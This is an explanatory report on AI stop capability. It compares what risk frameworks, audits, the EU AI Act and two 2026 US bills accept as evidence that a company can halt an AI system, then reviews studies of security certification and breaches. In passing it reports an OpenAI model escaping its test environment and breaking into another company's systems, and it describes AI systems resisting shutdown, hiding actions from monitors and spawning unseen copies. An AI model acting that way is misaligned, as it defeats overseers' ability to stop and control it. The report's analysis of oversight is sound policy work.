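# Does documented conformance to AI risk frameworks predict a real ability to stop a system?

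## What does it take to stop an AI system, and what do frameworks and certificates say about it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly run code, send messages and move money as well as answer questions, and when one acts wrongly, somebody has to halt it. *Stop capability* is the ability to halt an AI system's activity when needed, within a useful time, and to keep it halted.

Organizations mostly use documents to vouch for their ability to stop an AI system. A company adopts a risk framework, which is a published set of practices for finding and managing the harms a technology may cause. It writes a shutdown policy, names an owner for it, and often pays an outside auditor to review the arrangements. *Conformance* means meeting the written requirements of a framework, standard or law, with documents or an audit as evidence.

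Whether documented conformance predicts the ability to stop an AI system matters most to people who can't stop it themselves. A hospital that rents an AI service has to judge its supplier from outside, as does a regulator with a small staff and dozens of companies to watch. Both rely on documents because that is what they can get. If the companies with good documents are also the ones that can stop their systems, reading the documents is an easy and sensible check. If the two are largely unrelated, the documents provide only reassurance, and they may do some harm, since managers who trust their certificate have less reason to test whether they can stop the system.

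### The four stages of a stop

A hypothetical mid-sized company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. An agent is a program built around an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, without a person approving each one. This agent reads invoices from a mailbox, matches them against orders and sends payment instructions to the bank. One Friday evening, a supplier changes the layout of its invoices. The agent no longer recognizes invoices it has already paid and starts paying them again, sending out $2,000 every twenty seconds, or $6,000 a minute.

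To end this, somebody or something has to notice the problem (detection). Someone with the authority has to decide that the agent should stop, either at the time or through a rule set in advance (decision). The off command has to take effect (execution). Somebody has to confirm that no payments are still going out (confirmation). Any of these stages can fail even when the other three work.

Suppose the company's monitor flags any single payment above $10,000, but every payment is far smaller. The policy is sound, the engineer on call is awake and the off switch works, but nobody uses it until an accountant reconciles the bank statement on Monday morning, long after the account is empty.

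Now suppose the monitor works and the alert reaches the engineer within ten minutes. The agent also handles payroll, which is due out that night, and under company policy only the finance director, who is on a plane, can order a shutdown, so the engineer waits. One remedy is a rule that treats no reply as approval. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) describes such a rule at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Automated alerts page researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. OpenAI says it is working toward shutdown without a human in the loop for severe cases. Thirty minutes may be quick enough for a research experiment, but a delay that long would cost $180,000 with the payments agent.

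A quick decision to stop the agent can still fail in execution. The engineer's command ends the agent's process, but a supervisor program meant to keep the agent available restarts it half a minute later. Or the process stays down, but the bank works through two hundred instructions already in its queue, worth another $400,000. Engineers design software to survive crashes, which also makes it harder for an operator to keep a program stopped.

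Confirmation is the stage people most easily forget. An operator has to check that a stop has worked where the harm occurs, as well as where she gave the command. The control console shows the agent as stopped, and the engineer goes home. But earlier in the evening, the agent had started a second copy of itself to work off the backlog, under an account that the console does not display. The engineer could have found the copy only in the bank's records.

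The natural measure of the whole is the *time to stop*, which runs from the first unwanted action to confirmation that the activity has ended:

time to stop = detection time + decision time + execution time + confirmation time

If the four stages take 40, 25, 5 and 20 minutes, the time to stop is 90 minutes. The money stops flowing after 70 minutes, at a loss of $420,000, but nobody knows that it has stopped for another 20 minutes. If each stage works 95 percent of the time and the failures are unrelated, the probabilities multiply, so the full stop works about 81 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81). That calculation doesn't hold if failures are related, as when one network outage both cuts off the monitor's data and blocks the off command.

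A shutdown policy usually covers decision and execution by naming who may stop the system and how. Readers have to look elsewhere for evidence about detection and confirmation, and may not find any.

### What an auditor examines

A *certificate* is a statement by an outside auditor that an organization, within a stated scope, met a standard at the time of the audit. Its value as evidence that the organization can stop an AI system depends on certain details of audit practice.

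The first step in an audit is setting its scope, which the company proposes. The company may ask the auditor to examine its customer platform and leave out the finance department. The certificate then doesn't cover the payments agent, but the badge on the company's website looks the same either way.

Auditors also check only a sample of what is inside the scope, which works well for catching frequent lapses but poorly for rare ones. For a check that staff perform daily, an auditor might pull 25 of the year's records and see whether each is in order. If staff skip the check one time in twenty, a random sample of 25 will still show no lapses about 28 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 25).

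Audits also differ in what the auditor tests and over what period. One example is SOC 2, a type of report that American accountants issue on companies that provide services to other firms, often cloud and software companies. Strictly speaking, it is an attestation report and not a certificate, though buyers treat it as one. In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company's controls, meaning any arrangements to prevent or catch failures, were suitably designed on a single date. In a Type II report, the auditor covers a period, commonly six to twelve months, and also tests *operating effectiveness*, which is whether the controls worked in use over that period.

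For the payments agent, a Type I auditor would read the shutdown procedure, perhaps look at the off switch on a screen, and conclude that the agent would stop if people followed the procedure and the switch worked as labeled. A Type II auditor would want records of people following the procedure.

An emergency stop fits badly into this scheme. Most controls leave records because staff use them every week, but a stop may go a year without a *demand*, a real occasion on which somebody needs it. If nothing triggers a control during the period, the auditor notes this and does not test how it operated. A company can therefore hold a clean Type II report, the more demanding of the two types, even though the auditor never tested how its emergency stop operated.

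The wording of a company's controls also affects what a SOC 2 audit tests. The accountants' professional body sets the criteria, but each company writes its own controls to meet them. The auditor asks for drill records if the control reads "the operations team halts the live agent every quarter and records the time taken", but only checks that a manager reviewed a document if it reads "management reviews the shutdown procedure annually". Both companies receive the same kind of report. A customer who wants to know whether a company can stop its system will learn more from the back pages, where the auditor lists each control beside the test performed on it, than from the opinion letter. One of the optional SOC 2 criteria, on availability, does call for companies to test their recovery plans, but recovery means getting a system running again rather than stopping it.

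An audited company can therefore have the document without the ability to stop its system. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described the general pattern in 1977, arguing that organizations adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, and then keep those structures separate from daily work. *Symbolic adoption* means adopting a practice on paper, for legitimacy, without building it into daily work, while *substantive adoption* means building it in. James Westphal and Edward Zajac later found a clear example in American companies that announced share buyback programs and then bought back few or no shares.

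Symbolic adoption can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a compliance team writes a good procedure in March, an auditor reads it in April, and in June the engineers move the agent to a new cloud account without telling the compliance team. Stop capability is especially prone to this kind of drift because the document immediately helps the company win a contract or certificate, while any shortfall shows up only when someone needs to stop the system, which may never happen.

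Writing down a stop procedure is useful because it forces somebody to ask who may stop the agent when the finance director is unavailable. A company that responds by naming a deputy has fixed the decision stage, one of the four stages, through documentation alone. Documentation can do much less for execution and confirmation, which depend on how the software behaves when someone tries to stop it.

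### What the frameworks and laws accept as evidence

Texts on AI risk differ in whether meeting them takes a document, a working mechanism or a demonstration. A document shows that somebody planned how to stop the system. A working mechanism is something an examiner can inspect, such as an off switch with the right people on its access list. A demonstration is a record of people using that mechanism on a running system, including how long it took and a check that nothing kept running.

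The AI Risk Management Framework of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published in January 2023, is voluntary and sorts its recommended outcomes under four headings called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Outcome MANAGE 2.4 directly concerns stopping a system. It calls for mechanisms, in place and applied, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use, and for the people responsible to understand their responsibilities. A written procedure alone would not meet it. MEASURE 2.6 goes a little further by calling for a demonstration that the system is safe and can fail safely, and it lists response times to failures among the things to measure. But failing safely is something the system does by itself, so demonstrating it does not show that people can stop the system. NIST also does not certify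 or inspect companies, so a company that announces alignment with the framework has assessed itself and can support the announcement with a document alone.

Organizations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organization runs its AI work, including policies, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews by senior managers, and only indirectly how any one AI system behaves. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organization writes a statement of which ones apply and why it left out the rest. The control closest to stopping a system is the one on operation and monitoring, which requires the organization to define and document what ongoing operation needs, including monitoring, repairs, updates and support. Guidance in another annex mentions human reviewers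 with the authority to override an AI system's decisions. No control sets a time limit for halting a system or requires the organization to rehearse a halt.

ISO/IEC 42001 could have required shutdown drills. ISO 22301, ISO's standard for business continuity, obliges organizations to run a program of exercises and tests. A good ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might ask to see a shutdown drill, but a company without one could still pass.

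The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a stop button. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include those used for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can monitor their operation, notice anomalies, override an output, and bring the system to a halt in a safe state through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. These requirements cover three of the four stages (detection, decision and execution) but not confirmation. The evidence of conformity is a working mechanism, though for most stand-alone uses the provider assesses its own conformity, and a regulator checking it would start with the technical file. Other articles require providers to test high-risk systems before sale, and require the organizations that use them to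 assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A provider might well test the stop button under those rules, but Article 14 itself does not require a test with real operators on a live system.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems probably would not apply to the payments agent, because paying supplier invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed stand-alone uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Under those dates, the Act would not yet require any provider to include a stop button.

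The Act treats general-purpose models, the large models that other products build on, differently. Since 2 August 2026, The Next Web reports, the Commission has been able to require a provider to restrict a model on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. Under the Act, withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new customers, and recall aims to get it back or disable it where it is already in use. This legal power to order a stop does not establish in advance that the provider has the technical ability to carry one out. It also covers only the EU market, so a model withdrawn there may keep running elsewhere. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission has used the power, because the AI Office, the Commission's unit for such models, publishes nothing on the subject, according to The Next Web.

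Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models have written their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies. It found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Naver, Amazon and xAI covered only deployment, Magic and NVIDIA covered only development, and Cohere covered neither.

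In these policies, developers mostly promise to withhold a release or stop training if a test shows that a model has a dangerous capability, such as giving serious help with building a biological weapon, before adequate safeguards are ready. METR labels the commitments as conditions for halting "plans". OpenAI, for example, commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the risks, and Meta commits to stop development when a model reaches the critical threshold and no mitigation works. A company could comply fully with such a policy and still take a day to shut down an agent that is already running. None of the nine elements METR compared is a test of whether a halt is quick or complete. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developers still write the framework themselves.

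### Two bills before the U.S. Congress

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that deals directly with stopping AI systems, H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they cited a recent case in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They also said that no current rule requires developers of the most powerful models to keep a working ability to intervene, which is the gap they want to close.

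The details below come from the sponsor's print of the *AI Kill Switch Act*, dated ten days before the introduction. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days from enactment to issue a rule under which covered companies must maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- stop inference, which is the running of a model to produce outputs;
- terminate users' access to the system;
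- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk;
- shut the system down.

When writing the rule, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated scheme. Under such a scheme, a company might first slow a system down, cut its computing power, disable one of its abilities or move dependent operations to a backup, and shut it down only if the danger warranted it. The Secretary would also have to weigh the risk that a shutdown disrupts critical infrastructure, which is a larger version of the payroll problem in the invoice example.

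The bill would cover few companies. A covered system is one developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. A covered company must have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year and must make it available to outsiders. Read literally, the bill excludes a model that its developer runs only in-house, unless the Secretary uses the power to update the definitions.

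Under the emergency provisions, the Secretary may order the company to take any of the four actions after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Examples include interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, a system hiding its actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, unintended conduct that kills ten or more people or causes $100 million in damage, and loss of control more generally. The company must carry out the order, preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The Secretary then verifies compliance "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review".

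That last step is better than anything in the texts discussed so far because it treats confirmation as a separate stage and gives the job to somebody other than the company. But confirmation comes after the order. The bill does not require a company to show anyone beforehand that its shutdown works, so an official could learn on the day of the emergency that it does not. The bill also sets no maximum time for stopping and requires only that the company act "as soon as practicable".

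The possible fines supply some of the pressure that a required drill would have, and might lead a prudent company to rehearse voluntarily. The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it violates the section, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The smallest covered company, with annual revenue of $500 million, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so even the lower maximum exceeds its daily revenue. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so the higher maximum would be painful but bearable.

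Under another clause, however, a technical defect that leads to a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. This sensibly protects a company that tests its switch, finds it broken and repairs it. But as written, the clause treats a company that discovers the defect during a real emergency the same way. The definition of a covered incident also excludes anything that happens in structured testing, so companies can test without having to report to the government, but the government will not hear about the tests that go badly.

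The Secretary could fill part of the gap. The bill calls for voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, which might describe drills, and it grants a power to investigate without an emergency order. A duty to test systems in operation would have precedent, since EU law already requires certain large financial firms to undergo staged attacks on their live systems. Under the current text, though, a company could meet the shutdown requirement by having a mechanism, and could persuade most people that it has one by describing it.

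The second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), relies on inspectors. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on the same day with four colleagues. The bill grew out of a broader framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That framework, a June discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, already included regular outside checks. Mollenkamp reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that licensed verifiers would have checked every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue twice a year, and that NetChoice, a technology trade group,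 objected to an "aggressive auditing regime".

The *FRONTIER Act* would require large developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Once a year, a third party would audit whether the developer had "substantially complied" with it. The audit would therefore test conformance to a document the company wrote itself. The auditor would check for quarterly shutdown drills if the developer had promised them, but only for a response plan if the developer had promised nothing more.

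Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. This organization has the broader job of judging whether the framework, monitoring and risk mitigation are *adequate*. It must report at least every six months to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer must give it timely access to records, staff and systems, and under the bill the assessment also covers models used internally. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the verifier has seven days to file a supplemental report.

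The bill gives verifiers a reason to check models carefully. It requires the Commerce Department to set grounds for revoking an organization's license, including that models the organization verified turned out not to meet the required level of risk mitigation. That ground does not apply if the organization had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out. But a licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

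The bill does not mention shutdown drills. Whether verifiers would run them depends on the methods they propose in their license applications, which the department must find adequate, and on the minimum assessment requirements that the department sets by regulation. The bill gives verifiers the access and standing to ask for a drill, but they could also base their six-monthly reports on documents and interviews alone.

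The *FRONTIER Act* would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if no incident has occurred. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Each order must include a timeline for compliance. Unless it provides otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs, which could help keep a system stopped after the initial halt. A violation could cost $10 million a day, and a willful one could bring up to ten years in prison. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the bill includes no duty to maintain a shutdown capability and no step for the government to verify that an ordered suspension has taken effect.

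The two bills would also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's own procedure, unless another law expressly refers to that procedure. The Kill Switch Act does not refer to it. If Congress passed both bills as drafted, a developer that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that the order is unenforceable, and the dispute over jurisdiction would lengthen the decision stage.

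Neither bill had become law by late November 2026. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in early September. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, newly elected to lead the House Democratic caucus, wanted its shutdown powers passed in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress sits. For the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. CBS News's *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI, the largest developer in the field, has endorsed the idea of mandatory outside audits. That support had not led to a vote by mid-September, when Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the AI bills to clear committee had reached the House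 floor.

| Requirement | Evidence accepted on stopping | Demonstration needed? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Description and design of the company's own controls on one date | No |
| SOC 2 Type II | Records of controls in use over a period; no test of a stop that nobody had to use | Only if the company's own control promises one |
| NIST AI RMF, MANAGE 2.4 | In wording, a working mechanism; in practice, the company's own assessment | No |
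| ISO/IEC 42001 | Documents and records of a management system | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (high-risk systems) | A working stop function, usually on the provider's own assessment | Not in the article itself |
| EU AI Act, Commission power over general-purpose models | Compliance after an order to restrict, withdraw or recall | Not before an order |
| Developers' frontier frameworks, as compared by METR | A published commitment to hold back a release or a training run | No |
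| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A maintained technical capability; government verification after an order | Not before an order |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), annual audit | Substantial compliance with the developer's own framework | Only if the framework promises one |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), six-monthly assessment | A licensed verifier's judgment that risk mitigation is adequate | At the verifier's or the department's choice |

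## Do certified organizations suffer fewer breaches?

Public records cover too few AI shutdowns to compare certified and uncertified companies. The nearest field where researchers can attempt the comparison is information security, where companies have earned certificates for decades and many countries require them to report at least some breaches. The best-known certificate is for ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security. It follows the same management-system pattern as the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001, so evidence about one has some bearing on the other.

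A list of certified companies that suffered breaches proves little about certification, though skeptics like to cite such lists. Suppose 400 of 1,000 firms hold a certificate, and 4 percent of them suffer a breach in a given year, against 6 percent of the rest. Skeptics could then list 16 certified firms that suffered breaches, even though certified firms had the lower breach rate.

| Invented example | Firms | Breach rate | Firms with a breach |
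|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 400 | 4% | 16 |
| Not certified | 600 | 6% | 36 |
| All | 1,000 | 5.2% | 52 |

In this example, 16 of the 52 firms with a breach, or 31 percent, hold certificates, compared with 40 percent of all the firms. If certificates had no connection with breaches, about 21 of the 52 would hold one. Certified firms therefore have a third less risk of a breach than uncertified firms, although a journalist could still write an embarrassing article about the 16 that had one.

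News coverage makes the problem worse because reporters mostly write about large companies, most of which are certified. Suppose reporters cover only the 100 largest companies, and 90 of those are certified. Even if certification halved a company's risk of a breach, about four in five of the breaches in the news would be at certified companies. Individual cases can show how an audit missed a weakness, but not how often that happens.

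### Selection and reverse causation

Comparing breach rates is better than counting cases, but firms choose whether to seek a certificate, and their reasons may also affect their risk. This problem, called *selection*, can distort the comparison in either direction. A careful firm may apply because it expects to pass easily, which makes certificates look more effective than they are. A firm with valuable data may apply because its customers insist, but that data also attracts attackers, which makes certificates look less effective.

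*Reverse causation* means the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. A firm that suffers a breach in March may hire consultants, buy new security tools and earn a certificate by November. A researcher who surveys firms in December will find both the breach and the certificate, and a few hundred such firms can make it look as if certificates cause breaches. Better monitoring can mislead in a similar way, because a firm that watches its network closely notices attacks that a careless firm misses.

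How much selection matters depends on who is using the certificate. A hospital choosing a supplier needs to know only whether certified suppliers are safer, not why. Suppose the certificate in the invented example has no effect, and the 400 certified firms have fewer breaches only because careful firms apply. The hospital still does better by choosing one of them. But if a government then requires every firm to get certified, the breach rate across all 1,000 firms will still be 5.2 percent, and the certificate will no longer help the hospital choose. Regulators who want to make an AI framework compulsory therefore need evidence that conforming to it improves safety, which is harder to get than evidence that voluntary adopters are safer.

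### What Israeli firms reported

In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues used an unusually good survey to try to separate the effect of security controls from differences between the firms that adopt them. Israel's statistics bureau sent the survey to 2,500 private businesses with more than 10 employees, starting in July 2020. Firms were legally required to answer, and 2,020 did. They reported which of 20 security controls they used and whether they had "to handle any cyber security attacks in the past 12 months".

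The survey also asked about the cyber defense instructions for organizations, more than 140 pages long, that Israel's National Cyber Directorate issued in June 2017. Of the 993 firms that knew of the instructions, 384 said they had implemented them fully, and 609 said they had done so partly or not at all. Among the firms that reported full implementation, 42 percent had handled an attack during the year, compared with 49 percent of the others.

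That seven-point gap is the study's most direct evidence on whether claimed conformance predicts outcomes. Across all 993 firms, the incident rate was 46 percent. Learning that one of these firms claimed full implementation would lower its estimated chance of an incident to 42 percent, a small but real gain in information. These firms were answering a confidential official survey with nothing to sell, and three in five admitted to falling short of full implementation. A supplier filling in a customer's questionnaire has more reason to exaggerate, so the same answer there is probably less informative.

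By contrast, firms with more controls reported more incidents, even after Gandal and colleagues adjusted for size, industry and use of online services. Each extra control was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the chance of an incident. The researchers attribute this to selection and reverse causation, because attractive targets buy more protection, as do firms that have just been attacked.

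To get around this problem, they used an *instrumental variable*, a factor that changes how much of a treatment people get but affects the outcome only through that treatment. An ideal example would be a government lottery for free help installing controls, because winners and losers would differ only by luck. Researchers could then find the effect of the controls by dividing the difference in incidents between the two groups by the difference in controls.

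Israel held no such lottery, so Gandal and colleagues instead used a firm's claim to have fully implemented the 2017 instructions. They focused on six basic controls: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, encryption, and software that its maker still supports. After adjustment, firms claiming full implementation were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six. The published estimates imply that these firms were about 5.8 points less likely to report an incident. Dividing 5.8 by 15.4 gives an estimated fall of about 38 points in the chance of reporting an incident from having all six controls. For the riskiest firms, which are large companies with high revenue that use cloud services and sell online, that means a drop from 80 percent to 42 percent.

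The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 22 points and a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 81 points to a rise of 5. The p-value is 0.09, meaning that if the controls had no effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur about one time in eleven.

The instrument also may not be valid. It meets one requirement, since firms that claimed full implementation clearly had more controls. But it also has to be unrelated to anything else that affects incidents, and Gandal and colleagues interpret the claim as a sign that a firm is vigilant. A vigilant firm probably also trains its staff, reads its alerts and sets up its tools properly, and any of these could prevent incidents without adding to the list of controls. The calculation counts all of that benefit as an effect of the controls. The instrument is also self-reported conformance, so a manager inclined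 to give flattering answers might both overstate implementation and underreport attacks.

The incident rates for different groups of firms show the difficulty:

| Share of firms reporting an incident | Claimed full implementation | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| All six basic controls | 47% | 65% |
| Fewer than six | 38% | 41% |

Both groups with all six controls reported more incidents than either group without them. Among firms with all six, the reported incident rate was 18 points lower for those claiming full implementation than for those that did not. Gandal and colleagues attribute this to timing, because firms that followed the 2017 instructions probably had their controls before the survey year, while many others added theirs after an attack. The figures fit that explanation, but they would also fit if the firms claiming full implementation ran their controls better. Either way, the list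 of controls leaves out something important, which may be when a firm installed them or how well it uses them.

The researchers accept that the instrument is imperfect. Some firms probably followed the instructions because they had suffered an attack, and the researchers argue that this makes the true benefit larger than their estimate. That is reasonable for this flaw, but if vigilant firms also prevented breaches in other ways, that would make the estimate too high. Nobody can tell from the survey which error is larger.

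The outcome measure is also loose, because "handling" an attack covers failed attempts as well as successful ones. A firm that blocks an attack counts the same as one that loses its customer database. Only about a tenth of the firms that handled an incident reported any harm, too few for the researchers to study harm separately.

### Hospitals and their security tools

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) tests whether security spending works only when an organization builds the technology into daily work (substantive adoption) rather than adopting it for show (symbolic adoption). The study followed more than 5,000 U.S. hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and matched them with 938 data breaches. It measured security investment by counting how many of up to ten technologies, from antivirus software to iris scanners, each hospital had.

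The researchers inferred symbolic adoption with a statistical technique called a growth mixture model, without visiting the hospitals to see whether staff used these tools. The model assumes that the hospitals belong to two hidden groups, each with its own pattern of breach risk over time, and uses the breach records to estimate how likely each hospital is to be in each group. The researchers then checked which kinds of hospitals tended to fall into which group. Based on theories of organizations, they expected symbolic adoption in hospitals that were older, smaller, for-profit, faith-based, part of a small chain or slow to adopt new technology. One group matched all of those expectations, so they labeled it symbolic. They had also expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters, but those mostly fell into the other group.

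Angst and colleagues concluded that security investment is effective only for substantive adopters, and only after a year or more, but their estimates support a weaker claim. Across all hospitals, those with more security technologies had more breaches, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. The link between technologies and breaches grew stronger each year in the symbolic group and showed no clear trend in the substantive group. The researchers acknowledge that the benefit of substantive adoption looks more like avoiding a loss than improving performance.

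Even that contrast between the groups is shaky. The yearly trend, in log odds per technology, was 0.06 for the symbolic group and 0.02 for the substantive group. If the two estimates are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 0.03, so chance could easily produce it. The substantive group also started from a worse position, at 0.38 against −0.12 for the symbolic group. Adding eight years of trend gives 0.54 for the substantive group and 0.36 for the symbolic group in 2013, the last year of the study. An extra security technology was still associated with more breaches in both groups that year, and the association was stronger in the substantive group.

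The researchers' graph nevertheless shows breach risk rising steeply in the symbolic group and staying almost flat in the other. Most of that gap comes from how the model sorted the hospitals. By 2013, the model estimated the symbolic group's chance of a breach at 38 percentage points above the other group's, though only about 2 percent of all hospitals had a breach on record that year. If that estimate is roughly right, the symbolic group can contain no more than about one hospital in eighteen. The group seems to be a small set of hospitals with worsening breach records, so finding that it suffers more breaches is partly circular.

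The breach count of 938 also overstates the number of separate events. When a hospital chain suffered a breach, the researchers recorded one for every hospital in the chain, because most hospitals share a patient index with the rest of their chain. For 2005 to 2010, this method counted 515 hospitals with a breach, while an earlier study by Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson had found 234 using the same databases. In 2014, Kwon and Johnson found that hospitals that invested in security before any breach were less likely to suffer one later, which suggests that timing explains some of the bad results for security spending.

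Symbolic adoption may well be common in hospitals, but this study is weak evidence for it. The study is stronger evidence that a long list of security products does not, by itself, identify the organizations with fewer incidents. The same pattern appears in the Israeli data before any correction.

### Management standards and technical checks

In 2022, Øyvind Toftegaard of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) compared ISO/IEC 27001 certification with the technical security of Norway's grid operators, the companies that run its power lines. He found a significant positive effect for small operators, an inconclusive result for medium-sized ones and signs of a negative effect for large ones, according to his university profile, NTNU's *Øyvind Anders Arntzen Toftegaard*.

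Small operators may have had few security routines before certification, so the standard gave them some, while large operators already had routines and gained mainly paperwork. But large operators also run more complicated networks, and those that sought certificates may have had more problems to begin with. Norway has so few grid operators that each size group must be small, which makes the negative result especially uncertain. In his later doctoral thesis, Toftegaard concluded that regulators should combine managerial and technical requirements and vary them with company size.

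British data also point to a gap between security management and technical security. The UK government-backed Cyber Essentials scheme certifies five basic technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, limits on user access, malware protection and security updates. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which consultants carried out for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, surveyed organizations with and without the certificate, including 53 that held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but not a Cyber Essentials one. Of these 53, 42 percent, or about 22, said they met only some of the five controls. They weren't necessarily breaking ISO/IEC 27001's rules, because it lets organizations choose controls to suit their own risks. But a customer who assumed that an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covered all five controls would often have been wrong.

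Cyber Essentials began when a forerunner of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) investigated attacks on several large organizations. It judged that one or more of the scheme's five controls would have stopped each attack, according to *A decade of Cyber Essentials* by Anne W, who heads industry assurance at the NCSC. For the basic certificate, an organization assesses itself, a board member signs the answers and an outside body reviews them. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent technical tests. Both certificates last a year.

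There is fairly strong evidence that the controls would work if used properly. DSIT cites a 2015 study by Jose Such and colleagues, who examined 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet and judged that the controls mitigated 99 percent of them. In 2019 the same team examined 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one of 20 small and medium-sized businesses, and found that the controls fully mitigated 69 percent and partly mitigated another 29 percent. Neither study shows whether certified organizations keep the controls in place.

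Comparing successful attacks might have shown whether certified organizations suffer fewer breaches, but the consultants who did the evaluation decided that attacks were too hard to measure, because they can be rare and victims often prefer not to talk about them. The consultants mostly asked organizations for their opinions instead. Among 606 current and former certificate holders, 82 percent were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But the 516 organizations that had never held the certificate were similarly confident about their own security, which the consultants read as a likely sign of overconfidence. The certificate holders were not a random sample, since many received the survey from the firms that had certified them. The consultants also did not match the two groups in detail.

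Insurance claims are closer to a real outcome. Many small organizations that earn the certificate get a free cyber insurance policy with it. According to an NCSC review that DSIT cites, certified organizations made 80 percent fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy. Anne W reports that by 2024, certified organizations were 92 percent less likely to claim, according to data from the insurance provider. In a speech the UK government published that October, cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark presented the 92 percent figure as proof that the scheme works.

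Anne W's figure is good evidence that certified organizations claim less on their insurance, but weaker evidence that certification is the reason. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organizations held a certificate in February 2024. With fewer than 1 percent taking part, certified organizations could easily differ from the rest in other ways. They also get their policies at no extra cost, whether or not they expect trouble. Organizations without a certificate presumably have to seek out cover, and those who seek out insurance often expect to need it. Anne W does not give the number of policies or claims behind the figure, or mention any adjustment for size or industry.

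Insurance claims also reflect only some of the harm from breaches. The policy covers losses up to £25,000 and excludes money stolen electronically, according to *Cyber Liability Insurance*, a page by IASME, which runs the certification scheme. Only organizations with annual turnover below £20 million are eligible, so the claims provide little evidence about large companies.

Still, a figure of 92 percent means that certified organizations claim at about one-twelfth the rate of the others, and selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference. A real effect is also plausible because the scheme requires a short list of specific controls that block common attacks, and organizations must renew every year. To see how much testing adds to a written statement, researchers could compare claims from organizations that assessed themselves for the basic certificate with claims from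 similar organizations that passed independent tests for Cyber Essentials Plus.

### A safety certificate that did carry information

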